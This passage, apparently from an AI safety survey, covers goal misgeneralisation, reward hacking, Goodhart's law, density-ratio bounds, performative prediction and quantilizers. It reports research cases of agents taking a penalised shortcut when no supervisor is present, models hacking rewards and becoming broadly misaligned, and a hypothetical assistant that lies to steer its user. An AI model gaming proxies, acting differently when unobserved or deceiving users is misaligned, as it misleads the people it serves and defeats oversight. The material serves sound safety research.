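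The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". If the two unfamiliar squares on route A were each worth 10 points, the route would be worth 19, but the cautious robot would still take the route worth −7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give the pot of gold example, expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions to prevent this.

Other limitations matter more for third parties. The robot can be cautious only about rewards it considers possible, so someone has to include rewards that count outsiders' interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume a simple pattern of errors by the designer, and leave systematic mistakes, such as always forgetting the same people, to future work. If a car soaked pedestrians throughout training and its designer stated a reward that ignored them, inverse reward design would treat the omission as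 evidence that she didn't mind. The method can therefore reinforce an omission that was already causing harm in training, although it guards against harms that were missing from training.

### When the bridge moves

An agent can also fail when its reward does penalise lava. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small world in which an agent has to cross a lava lake by a bridge. The agent trains on one map, but in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower.

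Agents trained with two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each scored −72.5 and −78.5 on average on a new test map, where the best possible score is about 40. Some ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Their behaviour on the new map served no evident goal, so they had not learned a different one.

Leike and colleagues deliberately trained the agents on a single map. If the agents had practised with the bridge in many positions, the test map would have been familiar. They suggest two ways an agent could pass the test. It could watch for lava while moving and adjust its path, or it could choose the path that stays farthest from the lava on the training map, which leaves a margin for small changes.

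They also argue that designers should probably prioritise faulty rewards over failures like this one. An agent that falls into penalised lava loses reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust, whereas a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. The argument is sound for an agent that keeps learning, but that incentive doesn't help if the first fall is fatal or the lava damages somebody else's property.

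Some failures are much worse than others. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses five-by-five grids with one lava square, and counts running out of time as an acceptable failure but entering the lava as a catastrophe. An agent that stops when it is lost would do well on this measure even if it rarely reached the goal.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 in the lava world. The models saw the grid as text, their own symbol and the available moves, but weren't told the objective or which squares were dangerous. Average scores ranged from −54.67 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.54 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini went round the lava and reached the goal in one attempt, but in another it wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the gap and moved up into a lava square.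 These models had not trained on the original map, so their low scores reflect poor spatial judgement on an unfamiliar task and aren't evidence that a learned route had stopped working. Smaller models did well on this task after Çağatan and Zhao trained them on it with reinforcement learning.

In another of the 2017 tests, a yellow square lies on the shortest path to the goal. Stepping on it costs the agent 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and the agent can tell whether the supervisor is there. The designers want it to take the long way round every time. The supervisor was absent in half of the training runs, and both algorithms learned to take the shortcut in those runs. The penalty would therefore not prevent the shortcut in a deployment where the supervisor never appears. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar gap between reward and intended behaviour in language models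 after training. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, collected about 40 points of reward in a run that had not yet converged, but only about 25 on a hidden score that always counts the penalty.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, then competently pursues it in new situations. The standard demonstrations date from 2021 and 2022, and most used small agents in simple games.

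Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was at the far right in all 100,000 training levels. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had always led to the coin in training, so the agent had never needed to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end.

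This can be hard to see from the score alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent heading right often touches the coin in passing. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end, where the coin used to be, by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. Yet the *critic*, the part of the system that learns to predict future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The critic had thus learned a different stand-in for the coin from the one learned by the part that chooses actions.

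In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They define goal misgeneralization as behaviour that fits some other goal in a new situation, even though the system is still capable of the intended task. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to achieve it. The table gives three further experiments by Langosco and colleagues, followed by three by Shah and colleagues.

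| Task | In training | In the test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | Only yellow lines | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
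| Collect apples and avoid monsters | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps, with monsters often gone | Went on collecting shields and got fewer apples |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that knows the order | A partner that takes a wrong order | Followed the partner and lost reward |
| Work out sums, asking for unknown values | Ten worked examples with two unknowns each | No unknowns | Asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" |

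The yellow gem is the least convincing case, because the training reward didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered. An agent that chose the red line would have been guessing too. The experiment with the spheres is stronger because the agent could observe its own past reward, so it had the information it needed to see that its partner was going the wrong way. Shah and colleagues also found this failure in an existing system, rather than designing the task to produce it. In the monster game, the agent itself changed its surroundings by destroying the monsters.

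These results also support Turner's argument that selecting for reward selects for whatever accompanies it. They do not show that the agents contained a search process with an explicit goal of its own, and Langosco and colleagues say so.

They propose a formal test for goal-directed behaviour. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing one of a range of possible goals with its probability if the agent is following one of a range of fixed rules. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it scores badly but its path fits the goals better than the rules. They applied the test to four kinds of constructed path in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

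### How much damage competence does

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incapable one, because it can use its skills to reach very bad states. The sphere experiment supports this. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner ended with a large negative score.

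An incompetent agent is harmless only where doing nothing is harmless. A self-driving car that can't drive competently is dangerous on a road, for example. The agents that failed when the bridge moved had no competent plan, but still scored far below zero on average.

### Varied training

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Varying the layout and difficulty of the 100,000 levels had not helped because the coin's position never varied. Shah and colleagues confirmed that varying the coin's position prevented the problem. In the monster game, agents that trained for 100 steps at a time, long enough to experience a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents that trained for the full 200.

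More variety in training doesn't always bring a quick improvement. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

Designers also have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Because she always met her friends in restaurants, it learned to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever she preferred. When the pandemic begins and she asks for a video call, it talks her into dinner by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Varied training could have prevented this only if someone had thought of a pandemic. The dinner also endangers people Alice might infect, who, unlike her, have no chance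 to object to the booking.

Shah and colleagues list other conditions that are fixed in most training data, such as the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap, clean water. They caution that many of their examples were designed to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

Predicting which goal an agent will learn would help designers decide what to vary. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how training history predicts behaviour in new environments, using agents trained to pursue one object, or two objects one after the other.

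In simple cases, people can read an agent's policy and see that the agent learned the wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. The agent trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree was sufficient for that grid, but a reader could see, without testing it on a new map, that the agent had not learned to find the goal and avoid lava in general. A large neural network is far harder to read, and Shah and colleagues warn that using interpretability tools to select models might produce models that also deceive the tools.

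### What language models learn from narrow training

It is harder to say whether a language model has learned a goal. Shah and colleagues offer only a "possible" example, InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes, which would leave the shop with the loss. Perhaps the model had seen mostly innocent questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too. In that case the training signal was wrong, and the model learned what it was taught.

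*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) removes this ambiguity by training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A. Every training example is factually correct, yet the model learns to favour position A, and its behaviour also changes on questions unlike those in training. This closely resembles CoinRun, with position A in place of the right-hand end of the level. However, it is weaker evidence of a learned goal, because Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task that the system performs almost perfectly, and always choosing A takes no skill.

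The best-known case of harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training is *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material.

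The educational comparison also involved insecure code, so its result shows that learning to write such code was not enough to cause the wider change. The code's apparent purpose also mattered. One interpretation is that the models learned something general about what kind of assistant they should be. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes the more modest interpretation that narrow training erodes the safety behaviour that earlier training put in place.

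Neither interpretation requires a learned goal. The CoinRun agent was good at one identifiable thing, moving right, whereas toxic answers on many subjects don't show skilled pursuit of any one outcome. The CoinRun agent also always received the correct reward during training, while Betley and colleagues trained their models on harmful examples.

Reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring, can have similar effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that scores on misalignment tests rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards in training, and did not rise in runs where models never learned to hack. This suggests that learning to hack contributed to the rise, though the runs without hacking may have differed in other ways.

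Here the reward was faulty and its effects spread beyond the training tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise badly from it, so a failure in deployment can have more than one cause. But a rise in misalignment scores shows only a broad change in behaviour. To show that the model had learned a goal, researchers would have to identify one outcome that it reliably brings about in varied circumstances, as they did by moving the coin.

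### Changing what the training example means

*Inoculation prompting* tries to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading by asking for it during training. Because the model is following an instruction when it behaves badly, it may not learn to do so when nobody has asked it to. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on Qwen-2-7B, a small model, using hacks, which are programming solutions that pass a test by writing the expected answer directly into the code. The training prompts told the model to care only about passing the tests provided. Even when every training example was a hack, two of the four prompts left the model performing better than before training. With an equal mix of hacks and correct solutions, all four did. The paper's explanation is that the model could still learn to follow instructions and write proper code from the bad examples.

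In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable scored almost the same on misalignment as models that never hacked. The paper also tried to produce this effect by first training a model on synthetic documents so that it would believe hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief much more often than the original model, even under hostile questioning and in debate. It also judged its own hacks more favourably, but the documents did not protect it against the wider misalignment. A model's stated beliefs about hacking therefore do not reliably predict what it will learn from hacking.

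Inoculation also requires developers to anticipate the unwanted behaviour, because they have to ask for it. They could use it against a hack they had already found in the training data, but it would have been little use against a pandemic that nobody expected.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that make the problem easier to study. They trained a model on transcripts from several policies, each of which could behave differently on different kinds of task. They then applied reinforcement learning on only some of the tasks, and found that it selected the policies with the highest reward on those tasks.

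Suppose one policy solves 80% of programming tasks and handles customers' data carefully, while another solves 85% and leaks the data. If training covers only programming, it favours the second policy, which then leaks data in deployment. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately included such bad combinations, so their work shows how selection can go wrong but not how often these combinations arise on their own. They use the same approach to illustrate failures when the tasks in deployment, or their context in time, differ from those in training.

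### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Since designers can't put every situation into training, the agent has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider gaps in an agent's model of the world inevitable, whether the model is handwritten or learned, so they want agents to learn to recognise side effects as they occur. The self-driving cars that stopped for seagulls in Boston had a legitimate objective and only lacked information about birds. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they had learned a different goal.

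One way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to keep several models that all fit the training data and check whether they disagree. Shah and colleagues suggest that the agent should then defer to a person. In CoinRun, a policy that goes for the coin and one that goes right would choose the same actions until the coin moved, and the agent could detect the change from their disagreement. The method works only if the collection contains both policies. If going right is much easier to learn, training ten copies may produce ten agents that all confidently run past the coin, leaving no disagreement to detect. Shah and colleagues add that a system that acts only when all its models agree may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages their outputs depends heavily on the initial weight it gives each model.

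False alarms are a practical problem too. Suppose a company's robots clean 10,000 stains a day, and their usual cleaning product would damage the surface in ten cases. A detector that catches nine of those ten but flags 5% of the harmless cases will send staff about 500 harmless cases a day to review, along with the nine harmful ones. Staff who approve hundreds of harmless cases are likely to stop checking them closely.

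A new harm is even harder to detect when, unlike lava, it involves only things that appeared in training. Suppose a car has trained on dry streets with pedestrians and on wet test tracks without them. In deployment, it comes to a puddle beside a crowded pavement. Its sensors correctly identify the water and the people, both of which it has seen thousands of times, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects finds none. The harm comes from the combination of the two, which the car has never encountered.

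The detector could look for new combinations instead, but a hundred familiar kinds of object form 4,950 pairs, and most pairs missing from training are harmless. To pick out the harmful ones, the car would need the information that water splashes and that people dislike being soaked. If it had that information and its objective counted the pedestrians' discomfort, it could slow down without any detector. The car's measurements won't reveal the mistake afterwards either, because a soaked coat affects neither its speed nor its passenger's rating.

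### Asking for help

When a detector raises an alarm, a person can often supply the missing information easily. Someone watching the Boston cars could have explained the seagulls in one sentence. By asking about lava, Alice's robot could avoid it and still collect a second pot of gold, which worst-case planning alone cannot achieve.

The agent needs a safe way to wait for the answer. Alice's robot can stop in front of the lava, but a car that stops in traffic to ask about a puddle may cause an accident. Leike and colleagues suggest choosing a path with a wide safety margin, which gives the agent more time before it has to act.

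Whom the agent asks also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose asking the designer, who knows what she meant by her reward. She is also well placed to decide whether her robot should enter the lava, because she would pay to replace it. But if a car asks its passenger whether to slow down for a puddle, a passenger who is late for work may well tell it to drive on, since someone else would be splashed.

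## How optimisation moves an agent away from its training data

The bridge moved and the pandemic began for reasons unrelated to the agent. An agent can also end up in unfamiliar situations when the world hasn't changed, because it searches for high scores, and some of the highest come from situations its developers have little data about.

Suppose a delivery firm trains a program to score routes, using records of its drivers' trips. The score estimates, from 0 to 1, a trip's true utility to the firm, its customers and the people who live along the route. On 97.5% of the recorded trips, the drivers kept to main roads. These trips are worth 0.6, and the program scores them correctly. On the other 2.5%, the drivers cut through a narrow residential lane. These trips are worth 0.4, but the program scores them 0.8 because few of the residents' complaints reached the records. The average error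 is 0.025 × 0.4, or 0.01. It would be about the same on new trips by the same drivers, so a standard test would not reveal a problem.

The firm then lets an agent choose the route with the highest score, and the agent sends every van down the lane. The average score rises from 0.605 to 0.8, while true utility falls from 0.595 to 0.4. The average error is now 0.4, forty times the error in the test, although neither the town nor the scoring program has changed.

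### The density-ratio bound

Let μ₀(x) be how often situation x occurs in the training data, where x includes the action taken, and let μ(x) be how often it occurs under the agent's behaviour. The *density ratio* L(x) = μ(x)/μ₀(x) is how many times more often x occurs under the agent's behaviour than in the data. For the lane it is 1/0.025, or 40. If e(x) is the size of the proxy's error in situation x, the average error under the agent's behaviour is

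Σ μ(x) e(x) = Σ μ₀(x) L(x) e(x) ≤ L_max · Σ μ₀(x) e(x),

where L_max is the largest density ratio. The equality is a standard change of measure, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use to rewrite an agent's reward as an average over known behaviour. The inequality follows because replacing every L(x) with the largest one can only raise the sum. The gap between proxy and true utility is therefore at most the largest density ratio times the average error on the training data. With an average error of 0.01 and a ratio of 40, it can reach 0.4.

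The lane reaches this bound exactly, because all the error lies where the ratio is highest. If the program were wrong by 0.01 on every route, the gap would stay at 0.01 wherever the vans went. The bound therefore gives the worst case, which may not occur. But a maximiser tends towards the worst case, because it is more likely to choose a route if the score is inflated.

By this bound, the score may overrate the agent's behaviour by up to 0.4 and underrate the drivers' behaviour by up to 0.01, so the firm can be sure that the agent is an improvement only if the score rises by more than 0.41. The actual rise of 0.195 was too small to show this.

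If a situation never occurs in the data, its density ratio is infinite and the bound gives no protection. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad without contradicting anything the designer has observed.

A changed environment enters the same formula. Let μ₁(x) be how often x would occur if ordinary drivers worked in the new place. Then

μ(x)/μ₀(x) = [μ(x)/μ₁(x)] × [μ₁(x)/μ₀(x)].

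The first factor comes from the agent's choices and the second from the move. Suppose the firm lets the agent use narrow lanes at most ten times as often as local drivers do. At home, local drivers use them on 2.5% of trips, so the agent can use them on 25%, for an average error of 0.1. In a second town, local drivers use such lanes on 10% of trips, four times as often as at home. The average error with human drivers there would be 0.04, but the agent can use the lanes on every trip without breaking the rule, which gives an average error of 0.4.

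The two factors can also offset each other, as they would in a town with hardly any lanes. And the formula assumes that the proxy's error in each situation hasn't changed. If a school opens on the lane and the program has no record of it, the error there grows, and no density ratio computed from the old records will show the increase.

### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is roughly the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In one of them, *extremal Goodhart*, selecting for the measure leads to states of the world where the old relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

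They describe two ways this can happen. Sometimes the measure rests on a simplified model that is accurate enough in the ordinary range, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that is nearly straight where the data lie. In other cases the relation itself changes beyond some point. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the link between measured wind and damage is different in a severe storm. The lane is an example of the first kind, since the firm had too few trips there to learn how much they harmed the residents.

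An agent that reliably gets extreme scores must have a high density ratio, because extreme scores are rare in ordinary data. If one ordinary trip in a thousand scores above 0.9, an agent that always scores above 0.9 must have a density ratio of at least 1,000 somewhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that this kind of failure is especially hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply, with little or no warning, as the optimiser gets stronger.

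*Regressional Goodhart* is a milder form in which the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest measurements also selects favourable noise. The result is worse than its measurement but still better than average. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point on the measure brings half a point of the goal on average. Noise of this kind cannot explain a case where the goal falls as the measure rises.

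### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers commonly train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores as the proxy objective. Because human choices are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against each proxy.

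One of their methods, *best-of-n*, samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This limits the density ratio to n, since a given answer cannot turn up in n draws more than n times as often as in one. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the original behaviour by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new behaviour. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

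R = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first term is the initial gain. The second grows with the square of the distance and eventually cancels the first. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10.

| Distance d | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 2.5 |
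| 7 | About 5 × 10²¹ | 2.1 |
| 10 | About 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

These constants make the arithmetic easy but put the peak at far more answers than a developer could sample. If β were 0.2, the peak would come at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2. They chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, so it was accurate within the measured range.

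For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, R = d(α − β log d). They attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly under optimisation. Increasing the size of the optimised language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked. However, they compared only two sizes, and they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

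Gao and colleagues note that the curves resemble the rise and fall of utility in the model where an agent uses up scarce resources. They also acknowledge that their experiments leave out a further gap, between the labels people give and what people actually want. For example, a user choosing between two answers may ignore the harm that one of them would help the user do to someone else.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts on the answers in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in score.

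El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a proxy further stops raising true utility, from a strong form, in which it lowers true utility. They prove that the form depends on the *tail* of the proxy's error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, an extreme proxy score is probably the result of error.

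That proof assumed a particular setting, and earlier work often treated the error as independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption. When large values are rare for both the goal and the error, dependence between them does not change the kind of Goodhart effect. The paper also gives an example in which only the error has a heavy tail and over-optimisation occurs. A developer can't rule this out by checking that the average error is small, because a few huge errors may barely affect the average.

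### How far the data allow an agent to go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but the improvement followed no simple rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

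In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. They prove that the gain over the original behaviour is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The agent can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Similarly, a small K prevents the agent from concentrating on the best answers even when it can identify them.

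The formula implies that K should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by only log 10, or about 2.3. The benefits grow even more slowly. If p is 1 and K is not the limit, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the ceiling on the gain by about 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over this range, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score reached with any number of samples up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than the square root when the comparisons were noisy. The experiment shows that returns diminish steeply but is less decisive about the exact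 formula, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies.

In the mathematical model, an answer that the data contain no information about has an average expected value, so an agent that strays too far from its data wastes effort but does no unusual damage. This assumption may be reasonable for chatbot answers, but it would be a poor one for an agent with access to machinery, since most arbitrary ways of running a chemical plant are worse than the way its staff ordinarily run it. Aouad and colleagues cite a paper with a similar model, "Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe", for the result that optimisation over a large range of outcomes can be catastrophic with high probability.

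Collecting new comparisons during training also helps, because the developer can sample them from the agent's current behaviour, which brings the density ratio back towards 1. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. They assume that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to d. Collecting new comparisons also requires raters who can recognise what is wrong with the new behaviour. In the delivery firm's case, the raters would have to hear from the people on the lane.

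### Systems that change the people they serve

Besides changing which situations it meets, an agent can change the situations themselves. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, planners use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and a large enough group of windmills alters the wind. When a model's inputs describe people, the agent's actions may change their tastes and habits in the same way.

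*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general treatment of predictions that influence what they predict. If θ is the model in use and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it, the *performative risk* is the average error on that distribution:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on one example z. Since θ appears twice, a developer can't simply collect data and then find the model that fits them best, because using the new model changes the data. The usual response is to retrain repeatedly. If this process settles, the result is *performatively stable*, which means that no other model would have a lower error on the data that this one produces.

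Suppose a news site predicts what percentage of its readers want crime stories and gives crime that share of its front page. If the site showed no crime stories, 20% of readers would want them, and each percentage point of front page given to crime raises that demand by half a point. A site that starts by giving crime 20% finds that demand has risen to 30%. It retrains and gives crime 30%, and demand rises to 35%. The process settles at 40%, where the forecast matches demand. If each point of front page raised demand by more than a point, crime's share would grow until it filled the page.

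*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges quickly if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

A stable model can be poor even by the developer's own standard. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that its performative risk can be far above the minimum, and develops methods that minimise this risk directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods for reaching stability instead, which slow the changes between rounds or combine the results of several earlier rounds, and one that also protects underrepresented groups.

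At 40%, the news site's density ratio is back to 1, since its latest data come from its current behaviour. The bound then supports trusting the forecast, but demand for crime stories has doubled, and the objective has no term for the welfare of readers or anyone else. Minimising performative risk could make this worse, because the site can lower that risk by making readers easier to predict.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, they studied when learning systems act on the incentive to cause such a shift. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender can also raise its accuracy by changing its users, when its designers wanted it to make better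 predictions.

One experiment used a simulated news service with several types of user and article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The simulation is designed so that users become more interested in the topic of the top article, and types of user who like what they see return more often.

The ordinary version of the network learned only from its immediate errors, so training did not reward it for making users more predictable later. In another version, Krueger and colleagues trained 20 networks in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. They call this replacement process *population-based training*.

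Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests sooner and by more, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Among networks with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed users more when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below.

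Copying the most successful networks favours those whose users have become predictable, just as the plant owner's choice among a hundred control programs favoured polluters. The networks didn't need to plan this. The simulation shows that changing the training method can increase the shift while the objective stays the same. It doesn't show that real recommenders have such large effects, because Krueger and colleagues assumed that users respond to what they see.

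Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each network to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the users one network had influenced would pass to another. This *context swapping* worked in two simpler tests but not in the news service.

### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

One way to limit the density ratio is to stop the agent from maximising. In late 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A crash would hurt many people who had no dealings with the agent or its owner.

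A quantilizer needs a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these actions by the proxy objective, takes the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how common it is. An action in the best fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop out, so the density ratio is never more than 1/q. If c(a) is any cost of action a that is never negative, then

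E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · E[c] under ordinary behaviour.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise an average harm of 0.001 to at most 0.01. This limit has a considerable advantage over a tax, because the designer doesn't have to list the harm or know who bears it. If ordinary trading causes a crash on one day in a million, an agent that quantilizes over whole days of trading with q = 0.1 causes a crash on at most one day in 100,000.

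In return, the quantilizer gives up some of the gains from optimisation, because it takes a typical action from the best tenth and can't choose a brilliant one that no trader would take. Best-of-ten sampling also has a maximum density ratio of 10, so developers who sample only a few answers already apply a limit of this kind.

A quantilizer's protection weakens when it makes several choices in a row. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent takes a particular action at each of three steps, and an ordinary person takes that action 10% of the time at each step, so the person causes the disaster with probability 0.001. If the action has the highest proxy score at every step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses separately each time will always take it and is certain to cause the disaster. The density ratio of the whole sequence is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

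The designer can restore the original limit by having the agent quantilize once, over complete three-step plans. The agent then chooses from at most a tenth of ordinary behaviour, and the disaster has a probability of at most 0.01. This becomes harder as tasks grow longer, because the designer needs a realistic distribution of whole plans, including how people react to surprises.

### Penalising distance from known behaviour

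Another approach keeps the maximiser but subtracts a penalty for moving away from a known *base policy*. Unlike an impact penalty, this penalty compares the agent's behaviour with that of another agent. Chatbot developers often penalise the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the original model's. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they suspect the result depends on the training settings.

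*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy and true utility are correlated under the base policy, and defines *reward hacking* as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves true utility lower than it was under that policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and higher speeds normally go with shorter journey times. The optimised cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while everyone behind them waits indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation breaks down in a situation that the base policy almost never reaches.

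Their theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average density ratio under the agent's behaviour, minus 1. For vans that always take the lane, it is 39. If r were 0.8, the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy rose by more than about 3.7 standard deviations. With a χ² divergence of 1, the threshold would be 0.6.

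χ² reacts more strongly than KL divergence to rare but extreme departures. Suppose an agent behaves normally 99% of the time and otherwise does something that the base policy does once in a million cases. The density ratio of that action is 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because it averages logarithms, while the χ² divergence is about 100.

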